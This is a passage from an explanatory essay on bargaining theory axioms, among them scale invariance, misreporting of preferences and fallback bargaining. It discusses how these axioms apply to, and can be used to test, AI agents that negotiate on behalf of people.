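# Which bargaining axioms matter when AI agents negotiate for people

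## The bargaining problem and what an AI delegate may get wrong about it

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that deals with two parties who would both gain from an agreement but prefer different ones. Standard examples are wage talks between an employer and a union, and haggling over a price. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gave the theory its mathematical form. It reduces a negotiation to the payoffs each side would get from every possible agreement and from no agreement, then derives a single outcome from a few general assumptions. Those assumptions, and the alternatives later economists proposed, are the axioms of bargaining theory.

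People have begun to hand negotiations to AI agents. Such an agent is a *delegate*, the person or organisation it represents is its *principal*, and the other side, whether a person or another delegate, is the *counterpart*. According to *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal negotiating agents, a user who delegates a refund dispute or the sale of a bicycle hands over private information, a stake in the outcome and the authority to make binding commitments. The delegate does not receive a correct description of the negotiation, so it has to assemble one from its instructions, the counterpart's messages and whatever the platform displays. Each of these can mislead it.

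Several of the axioms limit how the agreement may change when the description of the negotiation changes, so each of these can protect against a particular kind of bad description.

### Splitting 100 units

Suppose two sides can share 100 units if they agree on a split, and get nothing otherwise. Side 1 has a delegate and side 2 is the counterpart. For now, let each side's payoff be the number of units it receives.

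The *feasible set* S contains every pair of payoffs (x₁, x₂) that the two sides could agree on. Here S is all pairs of non-negative numbers whose sum is at most 100. The *disagreement point* d = (d₁, d₂) gives the payoffs if talks fail, which here are (0, 0). Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that either side can bring about disagreement alone, since an agreement needs the consent of both.

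The standard model also assumes that S is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points of S stays inside S. In practice, this means the sides may agree on a lottery. A couple who cannot choose between the park and the cinema can toss a coin, and each person's payoff from the toss is the average of their payoffs from the two outings. Payoffs behave this way only if they are scores for which a lottery's score equals the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' scores. Nash noted that such scores are not unique. If u represents a person's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature.

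A *bargaining rule* F, usually called a "solution" in the literature, picks one agreement F(S, d) for every feasible set S and disagreement point d. Nash read a rule as a prediction of what rational bargainers would do, and other economists read it as the advice of a good arbitrator. A rule can also describe how an AI delegate behaves. However the delegate works internally, it turns a description of the bargaining problem into an agreement, so its behaviour against a given counterpart is roughly a rule, and we can ask which axioms it satisfies.

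### The axioms

Some axioms apply to one problem at a time. *Efficiency* requires that no other feasible agreement gives one side more without giving the other less, which in the example leaves only the splits that use up all 100 units. *Symmetry* requires that both sides get the same payoff if swapping them leaves S and d unchanged. *Individual rationality* requires that neither side gets less than it would from disagreement, so Fᵢ(S, d) ≥ dᵢ for both.

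Efficiency and symmetry are enough to settle the plain example at 50 units each, but solving lopsided problems also requires axioms that connect one problem to another. Thomson's (2022) survey *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* calls these axioms "relational" and those that apply to a single problem "punctual". Three relational axioms matter most here.

- *Scale invariance*: changing the zero or the unit of one side's preference scores does not change the agreement. In symbols, let λ replace each xᵢ by aᵢxᵢ + bᵢ, with aᵢ positive. Then F(λ(S), λ(d)) = λ(F(S, d)). If side 1 starts counting two points per unit, the even split appears as (100, 50) and is still the even split.
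- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (IIA): removing options that were not chosen does not change the agreement. If T is a subset of S, d stays the same and F(S, d) lies in T, then F(T, d) = F(S, d).
- *Individual monotonicity*: if the options improve for one side while the other side's best possible payoff stays the same, the first side does not end up worse off. The best possible payoffs form the *ideal point* a(S, d), where aᵢ is the most side i could get in any agreement that the other side would still accept over no deal. If T is a subset of S and aⱼ(T, d) = aⱼ(S, d), then Fᵢ(T, d) ≤ Fᵢ(S, d) for the other side i.

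Nash did not name the axiom now called IIA. Thomson prefers "contraction independence" because the usual name implies that the removed options were irrelevant. Luce and Raiffa had already objected in 1957 that removing options can be biased against one side, and that side would then seem to deserve some adjustment. The theory of individual choice has a related but different axiom, also called IIA, about how one person chooses from a menu.

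### Three rules and what separates them

The Nash rule picks the agreement, among those at least as good as d for both sides, that maximises the product of the gains:

(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂)

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks the efficient agreement at which both sides get the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

(x₁ − d₁) / (a₁ − d₁) = (x₂ − d₂) / (a₂ − d₂)

The egalitarian rule picks the best agreement at which both sides gain the same amount in the units given:

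x₁ − d₁ = x₂ − d₂

Nash proved that the first of these formulas gives the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and IIA. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced IIA with individual monotonicity and showed that only one rule, now called the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, satisfies the new set of axioms. The egalitarian rule goes back to Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*. As Kıbrıs states the theorem, it is the only rule that satisfies symmetry, weak efficiency (no other agreement is better for both sides at once), invariance to a shift in the zero of a utility scale but not to a change in its unit, and strong monotonicity (no side loses when the feasible set grows).

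The Nash rule violates individual monotonicity, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule violates IIA, and the egalitarian rule violates scale invariance. No efficient and symmetric rule can satisfy all three axioms, because Nash's theorem shows that the Nash rule is the only such rule that satisfies both scale invariance and IIA, and it is not monotonic. The proofs and counterexamples appear with the individual axioms.

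Kıbrıs compares the rules on a tariff negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country. The same arithmetic carries over to the 100 units, with side 1's share given first:

| How the sides score the units | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both: one point per unit | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Side 1: one point per unit; side 2: 10√y points for y units | 67 / 33 | 62 / 38 | 62 / 38 |
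| Side 1: two points per unit; side 2: one point per unit | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 33 / 67 |

In the middle row, side 2 is risk-averse, so it would rather have 50 units for certain than toss a coin for all or nothing. It loses units under every rule as a result, and loses the most under the Nash rule. In the last row, the only change to side 1 is how it counts its points. The egalitarian rule still gives it 17 fewer units, because the rule treats a point for one side as equal to a point for the other.

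Other axioms can take the place of IIA or monotonicity as the fourth, and they can lead to other rules. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) starts from a weaker version of IIA that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both satisfy, and arrives at the relative utilitarian rule. This rule rescales each side's scores to run from 0 to 1 and then maximises their sum.

### The five inputs

All of this assumes that somebody knows S, d and a. A delegate has to estimate them, usually under *framing uncertainty*, meaning that it does not know how closely the description it has matches the real negotiation. Its estimates fall into five categories, and the principal, the counterpart and the negotiation platform can influence its beliefs in each one.

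| Input | Principal | Counterpart | Platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side's preference scores | States its own priorities, often roughly | Reveals, hides or distorts its own | Sets the format: stars, points, prices |
| The list of options | Forgets some, forbids others | Proposes, withholds or invents some | Restricts them through menus and fixes their order |
| Each side's best option | Names a target that may be out of reach | Overstates what it could have had | Displays past prices |
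| The disagreement point | Knows its own fallback, sometimes badly | Bluffs about rival offers | Sets deadlines, fees and default terms |
| The grouping of issues | Decides what to delegate together | Asks to settle one issue first | Splits the talks into separate forms or threads |

A delegate can get even its own principal's scores wrong, because it learns them through a conversation. In *Project Deal*, a marketplace trial among staff at the AI company Anthropic, the company's model Claude first interviewed participants about the items they would sell, their target prices and their preferred negotiating style, according to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* (2026). A target price is less informative than a preference score, because the delegate cannot infer from it how much worse a price ten dollars lower would be for the seller, or whether the seller would accept that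 price for a faster sale.

Even a complete list of options can mislead a delegate. *Prism-1* (2026) surveys research showing that the order of options affects which one a language model chooses, partly because models pick some option labels more often than others. A platform that sorts the list therefore has some influence over the result, even if nobody intends it.

Each side's best option follows from the scores, the options and the disagreement point. It has its own line because the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule depends on it directly, and because errors in those three inputs can make it wrong too. If side 2 can get 20 units without a deal, side 1's best possible payoff falls from 100 to 80. A delegate that misses this outside offer gets both the disagreement point and side 1's best payoff wrong.

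The grouping of issues is the easiest input to overlook, but it can determine whether the parties gain anything. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter nine household objects without money. Under the Nash rule, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. On Nash's figures, Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5. If they had to settle the same objects one at a time, with the same preferences, neither would gain anything, because each transfer would leave the giver worse off and the giver would refuse it.

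### Redescription and misreporting

A description can go wrong in two ways. A pure *redescription*, or framing, changes only the words, units or layout and leaves the real options and payoffs as they were. *Misreporting* leads the delegate to believe something false about the options, the payoffs or the consequences of failure. *Framing Matters* (2026), a study of framing in language-model decisions, argues that existing work tends to conflate framing with persuasion or with changes in the facts. A delegate that decides consistently will not be swayed by a redescription, but it needs evidence to correct a false report.

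In the table, the risk-averse side 2 scores y units at 10√y and receives 33 units under the Nash rule. If it doubles all its scores, it still receives 33, because the Nash rule is scale invariant. But if it falsely claims that every unit is worth the same to it, it receives 50, about 17 more, without any violation of scale invariance. Kıbrıs attributes the general result to Crawford and Varian in 1979. Under the Nash rule, each side does best to appear as little risk-averse as its known preferences allow, whatever the other side does.

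The standard axioms also don't cover every redescription. *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining* (Nalebuff, 2019) recounts a negotiation between Nalebuff's company and a partner 2,000 times its size over how to split $5 million in savings on ingredients. The partner argued that money meant little to it, so it needed 80% of the savings to be as pleased as the small company would be with 20%. Nalebuff's side replied that if money meant so little to the partner, giving up 80% would hardly hurt it. The partner was measuring the dollars as gains over no deal, while Nalebuff's side was measuring the same dollars as sacrifices from the ideal outcome.

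For a straight-line split like this one, both arguments fail under scale invariance, and the Nash rule gives each side half. When the frontier of the feasible set bends, the result can depend on whether the parties measure gains or sacrifices. In Nalebuff's example, two people divide a serving of broccoli, and one of them has no use for more than two thirds of it. Nash's axioms give each person half when applied to gains, but give the person with the smaller appetite only a third when applied to sacrifices. A counterpart that understands this will choose whichever description gives it more, and can do so without lying.

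### From an axiom to a test

Grading a delegate is hard because nobody knows the correct agreement in most real negotiations. Software engineers have long had the same problem with programs whose right answer is unknown, and one of their responses is metamorphic testing, which doesn't require judging any output on its own. As the survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the tester runs the program on several related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related to each other as a correct program's would be.

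A relational axiom specifies how the agreements in two related problems should compare, so a tester can give the delegate both problems and compare the results. To test scale invariance, the tester can present the 100-unit problem with side 1's payoffs in points from 0 to 100, then start afresh with the same payoffs on a scale from 0 to 200. The two agreements should match when converted back into units. To test IIA, the tester can take a problem that the delegate settled at 50–50 and remove every split that gives either side more than 70 units. The delegate should still settle at 50–50.

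A test of monotonicity checks the direction of change between two versions of a problem, rather than whether the outcomes match. This still counts as a metamorphic relation. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses a definition that covers outputs that stay the same or "change predictably". For example, the first version could let side 1 use at most 60 units, and the second could raise the limit to 100. Side 2's best possible payoff is 100 in both versions, so side 1 should not get less in the second.

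Researchers already run tests of this type on language models outside bargaining. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) defines an agent as perfectly invariant to a transformation if its output on every problem is equivalent to its output on the transformed problem. The tester has to choose what counts as equivalent. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares the final state of the system, such as a booked meeting, and ignores differences in wording and intermediate steps. That seems the right standard for a delegate too, since two transcripts may differ in every sentence and still end in the same contract.

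Few delegates will satisfy an axiom perfectly, so it is useful to measure how far they deviate from it. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) pairs each of its choice axioms with an index of how closely a model obeys it. In one check, the labels A and B stand for the same investment portfolio, so an unbiased model should choose each label with 50% probability.

There is also a precedent with human bargainers. In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) gave pairs of participants in Paris and Tokyo five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens. Over up to 12 rounds, the researchers varied how many eggs the hens laid, how heavily production was taxed and what each side kept if talks failed. They judged the axioms by comparing agreements across these situations.

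A delegate's results need to be compared across problems because one good result reveals little about how it bargains. A delegate that splits 100 units evenly might be following any of the three rules, or none. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) similarly found that people, language models and statistical agents achieved similar total gains in a trading game despite bargaining in very different ways.

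The two descriptions in a test must describe the same real negotiation, or differ only in the way the axiom specifies. Matching payoffs are not enough. In *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries*, de Clippel (2009) constructs five problems with the same feasible set and disagreement point. In one, two people share up to four dollars and care only about the money. In another, they share four apples and four bananas, and one of them counts pieces of fruit while the other wants a balanced mix. Bargaining rules of the kind defined above must treat these two problems alike because their only input is payoffs, but a delegate might have a good reason to settle them differently.

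### Where this reading of the axioms stops

A delegate can be consistent and still be a bad representative. For example, a delegate for side 1 might always concede everything, leaving side 1 with 0 and side 2 with 100. Economists call this a dictatorial rule, with side 2 as the dictator. Kıbrıs notes that it satisfies scale invariance, IIA and even strong monotonicity, so it would pass every paired test above. Only symmetry rules it out, and symmetry is one of the axioms a tester can check only by knowing the real problem. Such a delegate is more plausible than it may seem, since the language models in *Strategic Tradeoffs* bargained conservatively and accepted most offers.

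A well-informed agent can still bargain badly. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that language-model agents given information about the other side's preferences modelled them accurately and early, yet opening offers shaped the final agreements more than the actual preferences did. An opening offer does not change S or d, although it can carry some information about whoever makes it.

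The deeper limit is that the case for IIA depends on Nash's assumption that each bargainer "has full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". Nash argues that two people who would settle on a certain bargain should be willing to rule out some of the others, and that doing so should change nothing. They narrow the set together and both know what they have removed. When a counterpart conceals an option from a delegate, the feasible set stays the same, but the delegate sees only part of it. A delegate that satisfies IIA loses nothing if it would never have settled on the hidden option, but the axiom does not help if that option was the best agreement available.

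Economists have models of bargaining with private information, and Kıbrıs points to Myerson's 1984 work as a starting point. Instead of full knowledge, those models use probabilities over what each side might want. A delegate would have to guess these probabilities from a short interview and a stranger's messages.

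## Scale invariance: when preference scores have no reliable unit

Before a delegate can apply a bargaining rule, it has to turn its principal's preferences into numbers, and those numbers depend partly on how the delegate sets the scale. Suppose a delegate is selling a used camera. It assigns 0 to the worst sale the owner would consider and 100 to the best. Then it describes a sale in between and asks what chance of the best sale, with the worst sale otherwise, would be equally good. If the owner says 70%, the sale in between scores 70. If the delegate had assigned 20 to the worst sale and 25 to the best, the same answer would have produced a score of 23.5. Both sets of scores predict the same choice between any two gambles over these sales.

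The owner supplies only the 70%, while the delegate sets the zero and the unit. The buyer's delegate runs its own interview with its own starting scores, so 10 points for the seller need not be equivalent to 10 points for the buyer. Nash assumed that each bargainer could accurately compare their own desires, which is a much weaker assumption than that they could compare their desires with someone else's.

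### A tenfold change of unit

Suppose both sides of the 100-unit problem care only about money and score no deal at zero. Side 1 counts one point per unit. Side 2 counts 0.1 points per unit, perhaps because its delegate used a 10-point scale and side 1's used a 100-point scale. If side 1 receives x units, the egalitarian rule requires equal gains in points:

x = 0.1 × (100 − x)

The solution is about 9.1, so side 1 gets about 9 units and side 2 gets about 91. The same rule gave them 50 each when both sides scored one point per unit, even though the amount of money and what each side wants are the same in both cases.

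The Nash rule maximises x × 0.1(100 − x). The factor 0.1 shrinks the product by the same proportion at every split, so the maximum is still at x = 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule sets x/100 equal to 0.1(100 − x)/10, so the unit cancels. Both rules use gains over no deal, so adding a constant to all of one side's scores doesn't change the split either.

Among the other rules that fail this test, Kıbrıs mentions the utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of the scores, and a family of rules that minimise the distance between the agreement and the ideal point. The table adds both to the example. The last row uses straight-line distance, and side 1's share is given first.

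| Rule | Both sides: one point per unit | Side 2: 0.1 points per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Egalitarian | 50 / 50 | 9 / 91 |
| Largest sum of scores | any split | 100 / 0 |
| Closest to the ideal point | 50 / 50 | 99 / 1 |

A counterpart gains by making its scores small if the delegate is egalitarian, or large if the delegate adds up the scores. A principal who asks for "the best outcome overall" may be asking for the sum without realising it. The relative utilitarian rule stops the sum from depending on each side's choice of scale by rescaling their scores by their range, but the outcome then depends on each side's best option.

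Scale invariance only helps if the delegate scores the agreements and the disagreement point on the same scale. The scale's zero can be arbitrary, but a delegate that assumes failing to reach a deal scores zero can get too little for its principal. Suppose two sides are dividing 100 units, and side 1 could get 40 elsewhere. Side 1 gets 70 units under the Nash rule, its 40 plus half of the remaining 60. If its delegate scores the possible splits from 0 to 100 and treats no deal as 0, side 1 gets 50 units instead of 70.

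### When the scale bends

Changing the zero or unit of a preference scale shifts or stretches the whole scale evenly. Scale invariance protects against errors of this kind, but not against a delegate getting the *shape* of the scale wrong. When the delegate is dividing money, that shape mostly reflects how its principal feels about risk.

The risk-averse side 2 scores money by its square root. Side 1 scores its share x of the total at x, and side 2 scores the rest at √(1 − x). The Nash rule maximises x√(1 − x), which peaks at the same point as its square, x²(1 − x), at x = 2/3. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the two sides' scores must be equal because each side's best possible score is 1, so x = √(1 − x). Squaring gives x² + x − 1 = 0, so x is about 0.618.

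Side 2 receives less as its scale becomes more curved. The second column gives the guaranteed payment that side 2 would value as much as a coin toss between 100 units and nothing.

| Side 2's score for a share y | Certain payment equal to the coin toss | Side 2's units under Nash | Side 2's units under Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Square root of y | 25 | 33 | 38 |
| Fourth root of y | 6 | 20 | 28 |

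If a delegate puts its principal in the second row when the principal belongs in the first, the principal loses 17 units under the Nash rule and 12 under Kalai–Smorodinsky. This mistake is easy to make. A principal asked to rate outcomes out of 10 might give a quarter of the money a 5 because it would be a decent result. If the delegate treats that rating as the kind of score the theory requires, it has put its principal in the second row, since the square root of a quarter is a half. But the principal never said anything about gambles, and might well prefer the coin toss to 25 units.

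### Does caution always cost money?

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved a general version of this result in 1981. *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) states that, in their result, a bargainer does better under either the Nash or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule if its opponent is replaced by someone with the same preferences over riskless outcomes but a more concave utility function. The theory represents risk aversion with a concave utility function, in which each extra unit adds no more to the score than the one before.

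The theorem applies to agreements whose outcomes are certain, such as a division of money. Roth and Rothblum (1982) showed in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* that the effect can reverse when an agreement might leave one side worse off than no deal. The more risk-averse that side is, the better the terms it needs to accept the risk.

Suppose a client would gain 100 units from a repair job. The contractor has a 50% chance of facing an 80-unit bill for parts, and the fee cannot depend on whether the bill arrives. A risk-neutral contractor expects to pay 40 for parts, so the Nash rule sets the fee at 70 and each side expects to gain 30. But at that fee, the contractor loses 10 if the bill arrives. If the contractor counts each unit of loss twice, the Nash fee rises to about 77.

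So the delegate needs to know where the risk is. Overstating the principal's caution costs money when the principal is splitting a refund. For a contractor on a fixed fee, it is understating caution that costs money, and it also leaves the contractor with a risk they didn't want.

The result also depends on how the sides bargain. Osborne studied a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give in and neither knows exactly what kind of opponent it faces. There, a bargainer can do worse against a more risk-averse opponent, and may want to look more cautious than it is. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* finds that risk aversion can raise a bargainer's payoff even without private information, when the sides take turns making offers and discount the future. I would therefore apply "never look cautious" only to dividing a guaranteed sum under the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky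 rule, and I expect it to fail fairly often elsewhere.

### Misreporting preferences

A counterpart can bend its scale on purpose. Crawford and Varian's 1979 result, that each side does best under the Nash rule to look as little risk-averse as it can, rests on two assumptions. Everyone knows how each side ranks the certain outcomes (both want more money, say), and each side may report only concave scores. Kıbrıs works through a small version in which each side picks its report from a short list. Carried over to the 100 units, side 2 receives:

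| | Side 1 reports x | Side 1 reports √x | Side 1 reports 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side 2 reports y | 50 | 67 | 50 |
| Side 2 reports √y | 33 | 50 | 33 |

Side 1 gains nothing by doubling its scores, and either side gets less money if it reports the square root of the amount, whatever the other side reports. Both sides therefore report scores that rise in a straight line with money, and they split the money equally, even if both are in fact cautious about risk.

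A delegate dividing a guaranteed sum under the Nash rule can therefore score money at a constant rate without trying to estimate the principal's caution. But a delegate who followed this policy for the repair job would have undercharged by about 7 units.

The restriction to concave reports matters too. Suppose side 2 claims that it mostly cares about getting nearly everything, and reports a score of y² for a share y. If the sides may agree on lotteries, the Nash rule leads to a coin toss for all 100 units, which gives side 2 an average of 50. Without lotteries, a delegate that maximises the product gives 67 units to side 2. Few real negotiations allow a coin toss, so a delegate should be suspicious of a counterpart that claims to have little use for a moderate share.

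With several goods, a side can also lie about which ones it prefers, and no single report is then best against everything the other side might do. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, looked for pairs of reports at which neither side gains by changing its own. He found that some of these pairs lead to a surprisingly good outcome, called an equal-income competitive equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each side starts with half of every good and trades for the bundle it likes best among those it can afford, at prices where the two sides' choices use up exactly what is available. The result holds for a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky.

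Suppose two firms share a workshop for 10 weekday hours and 10 weekend hours. Firm 1 values a weekday hour twice as much as a weekend hour, and firm 2 has the opposite preference. If each starts with 5 hours of each kind and can trade them one for one, firm 1 ends up with all the weekday hours and firm 2 with all the weekend hours. In the misreporting game, the firms can reach the same outcome by both claiming to value all hours equally. If firm 2 makes that claim, firm 1 can get at most 10 hours, and the 10 it values most are the weekday hours.

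But according to those reports, any division that gives each firm 10 hours is equally good. The tie-breaking rules in Sobel's game give each firm the hours it wants here. Without such rules, two delegates that both feign indifference could just as easily agree on 5 weekday and 5 weekend hours each, which both firms like less.

Kıbrıs extended the analysis to other efficient and individually rational rules, and to exchanges in which each side brings its own goods. When two sides trade private goods, every equilibrium in which both report a fixed value per unit of each good leads to a competitive outcome of this kind. Equilibria with other reports can be inefficient, so a planner could restrict reports to that form, as a platform does if it asks for one fixed weight per item. However, two delegates that know little about each other may never reach an equilibrium.

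### Why rankings are not enough

If the shape of the scale is easy to misjudge and distort, a delegate might drop scores and ask only for a ranking. Hazon, Erlich and colleagues (2024), in *Negotiation strategies for agents with ordinal preferences*, note that rankings are thought to be easier to get from people than scores, and that converting rankings into scores requires substantial assumptions.

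A rule that uses only rankings must satisfy *ordinal invariance*, which means the agreement stays the same under any change of scores that preserves each side's order, including nonlinear changes. Lloyd Shapley showed in the 1960s that no reasonable rule can meet this requirement when two sides divide something continuous, like money. Kıbrıs demonstrates the argument with a single example.

Suppose each side's score is its share of the money, so the efficient pairs of scores are those that sum to 1. Replacing side 1's score u₁ with √u₁ and side 2's score u₂ with 1 − √(1 − u₂) preserves each side's ranking of outcomes, since more money still means a higher score. The new scores also sum to 1 at every efficient split, because √(1 − u₂) = √u₁ whenever u₁ + u₂ = 1. The feasible set and the disagreement point are unchanged.

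However, a 25/75 split that used to score (0.25, 0.75) now scores (0.5, 0.5), and an even split now scores about (0.71, 0.29). A rule that chose (0.5, 0.5) before must choose it again, because the set of payoffs is the same. It therefore picks an even split under the old scores and 25/75 under the new ones, although neither side's ranking has changed. Only no deal, everything for side 1 and everything for side 2 keep the same scores, so an ordinally invariant rule has to pick one of those three.

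Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, thought this reflected what bargaining is, since bargainers must decide both what they want and how badly they want it. INET's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* makes the related point that two people who both prefer more cake to less have identical rankings, so a rule based on rankings could treat them differently only because of what happens if they fail to agree.

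The impossibility applies only to two-party bargaining. For three parties, Kıbrıs describes a rule attributed to Shapley and Shubik that is efficient, symmetric and ordinally invariant, but a delegate bargaining with one counterpart can't use it.

### Fallback bargaining

Shapley's argument doesn't apply to a finite list of options. It relies on the fact that splits on a continuous frontier can move into each other's places while keeping their order. With six ranked options, the only rearrangement that keeps the order leaves every option where it is.

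Fallback bargaining (Brams and Kilgour, 2001) works on such lists. Each side ranks all the options. They start with their first choices, then add their second choices, then their third, and stop as soon as both sides have included the same option.

Two sides negotiate over six versions of a service contract, numbered 1 to 6. In rankings from an example by Hazon and colleagues, side 1 orders them 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 from best to worst, and side 2 orders them 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5.

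| Step | Side 1 accepts | Side 2 accepts | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | none |
| 2 | 6, 5 | 1, 3 | none |
| 3 | 6, 5, 4 | 1, 3, 2 | none |
| 4 | 6, 5, 4, 3 | 1, 3, 2, 6 | 3 and 6 |

The procedure ends in a tie between contracts 3 and 6. An equivalent calculation, which will be useful later, gives each option a score for each side, equal to the number of options that side ranks beneath it. It then picks the option for which the lower of its two scores is highest. That lower score is 2 for contracts 3 and 6, and less than 2 for every other contract.

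Fallback bargaining needs somebody to collect both rankings and run the procedure. Hazon and colleagues studied a protocol, introduced by the economist Nejat Anbarci, that two delegates can run themselves. They take turns proposing an option. If the other side accepts, that option becomes the agreement, and if it refuses, the option is removed. If only one option remains, it becomes the agreement. The model assumes that both sides prefer every option to no deal, so a delegate would have to strike out unacceptable options first.

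With six contracts and side 1 proposing first, side 2 can refuse three offers and side 1 can refuse two before only one contract is left. Side 2 can therefore avoid its three worst contracts (6, 4 and 5) and side 1 its two worst (2 and 1), which leaves only contract 3. If both sides know each other's rankings and play well, they propose and refuse contracts 5, 1, 4, 2 and 6 in that order, then settle on 3.

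If side 2 proposes first, the numbers of refusals swap and the result is contract 6, which is side 1's favourite rather than its fourth choice. Hazon and colleagues prove that the equilibrium agreement is always one that fallback bargaining would select, and that when the two orders of play give different agreements, those are the two tied options. Whoever decides which delegate opens can therefore sometimes decide the outcome.

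In an experiment from the same paper, 150 people used the protocol, with both rankings visible, against each other or against an agent that played the equilibrium strategy. People often departed from the strategy but still tended to reach the equilibrium agreement, and the agent did significantly better than the human negotiators.

When the rankings are private, the guarantee is much weaker. A delegate can still secure something from the upper part of its own ranking by using its refusals on its worst options. But Hazon and colleagues prove that no pair of strategies is in equilibrium for every combination of rankings the two sides might have. In their counterexample, side 1 ranks six options 6, 3, 4, 5, 2, 1, and side 2 ranks them 4, 5, 3, 6, 2, 1. If both follow their true rankings, they settle on option 4. If side 1 instead acts as though options 4 and 5 were its two worst, they settle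 on option 3, which it prefers. So even without scores, a counterpart can misreport its preferences by pretending to dislike the options the other side likes most.

### How a decoy breaks a tie

Fallback bargaining is also sensitive to options that nobody will choose. Suppose there are two options, A and B. Side 1 prefers B and side 2 prefers A, so the procedure ends in a tie. Then somebody adds an option C that both sides consider worse than B, so that side 1 ranks the options B, C, A and side 2 ranks them A, B, C.

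After two steps, side 1 accepts B and C, side 2 accepts A and B, and the outcome is B. Scoring each option by the number of options a side ranks below it gives the same result. B scores 2 for side 1 and 1 for side 2, so its lower score is 1. A scores 0 for side 1, so its lower score is 0. Side 1 has turned a tie into its preferred outcome by adding C as a decoy.

This example comes from *Reason-Based Choice* (2009), in which de Clippel and Eliaz use fallback bargaining to explain why decoys sway individual shoppers. They treat a person torn between price and quality, for instance, as two bargainers. One of the axioms from which they derive the rule requires this response to a dominated option, so fallback bargaining necessarily has this sensitivity.

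Before negotiating, a delegate could delete every option that is worse for both sides than some other option. That removes C and restores the tie, provided the counterpart has ranked C honestly. But a decoy doesn't have to be worse for both sides. Suppose again that side 1 prefers A and side 2 prefers B, and that side 2 adds an extreme demand, which it likes best and side 1 likes least. Side 1 now ranks A first, then B, then the demand, while side 2 ranks the demand first, then B, then A. B is the only option that neither side ranks last, so it wins, and side 2 gets the option it originally preferred.

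Not every ordinal rule has both weaknesses. *The Attraction and Compromise Effects in Bargaining* (Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen, 2021) compares the predictions of several rules. The ordinal egalitarian solution ignores the dominated decoy but still responds to the extreme demand. Versions of the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules adapted to finite lists also ignore the dominated decoy, but they differ in whether they respond to the extreme demand.

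De Clippel and Eliaz describe fallback bargaining as an egalitarian criterion applied to rankings. It still relies on a unit, which is one place on the list, so it is vulnerable to anyone who can add options and change how many places separate A from B. Rankings are therefore a good substitute for a delegate's scores when a trusted party has fixed the list in advance, but a poor one when the counterpart can keep adding to it.

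### The case for comparing gains

The unit of each side's scores is sometimes meaningful, although scale invariance treats it as meaningless. Suppose two hospital departments share 100 hours on a scanner. Department 1 needs one hour per patient, and department 2 needs ten. If each department's score is the number of patients it treats, this is the same problem as the tenfold change of unit, but the factor of 0.1 is now real, because department 2 treats a tenth as many patients per hour.

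The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still give each department 50 hours, so department 1 treats 50 patients and department 2 treats 5. A manager might reasonably object for either of two opposite reasons. If the departments should benefit equally, department 2 needs 91 hours, and each department treats about 9 patients. If the hospital should treat as many patients as possible, department 1 needs all 100 hours. Both objections compare the number of patients treated across departments, which scale invariance rules out.

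Shapley argued that such comparisons enter bargaining anyway. He considered an outcome acceptable only if some pair of weights on the two sides' scores makes their weighted gains equal and the total of those gains as large as possible. The even split of scanner hours meets both conditions if each patient in department 2 counts as much as ten in department 1. The Nash rule therefore implies relative weights for the two departments' patients, but those weights come from how slowly department 2 works, which has no obvious bearing on how much its patients matter.

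Myerson (1977) gives a more formal argument for comparing gains in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility*. He shows that any rule that meets four conditions must equalise the two sides' gains on some pair of utility scales. One condition concerns sequences of bargaining problems, so a principal who wants consistent results across several rounds of talks may have to accept some comparison between the sides. People seem willing to make such comparisons, since the pairs of bargainers that Navarro and Veszteg observed in the laboratory did not respect scale invariance.

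Whether a delegate can rely on a unit depends largely on who supplies it. The hospital can count its patients, and both departments answer to the same management, which can decide whether equal benefit or total benefit matters more. Nalebuff's large partner wanted 80% of the savings because money meant little to it. It was in effect proposing the egalitarian rule, with each of its dollars counted as a quarter of one of the small company's. Nobody could check that fraction, and the partner would have gained even more by naming a smaller one.

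## Independence of irrelevant alternatives: when options are added, hidden or invented

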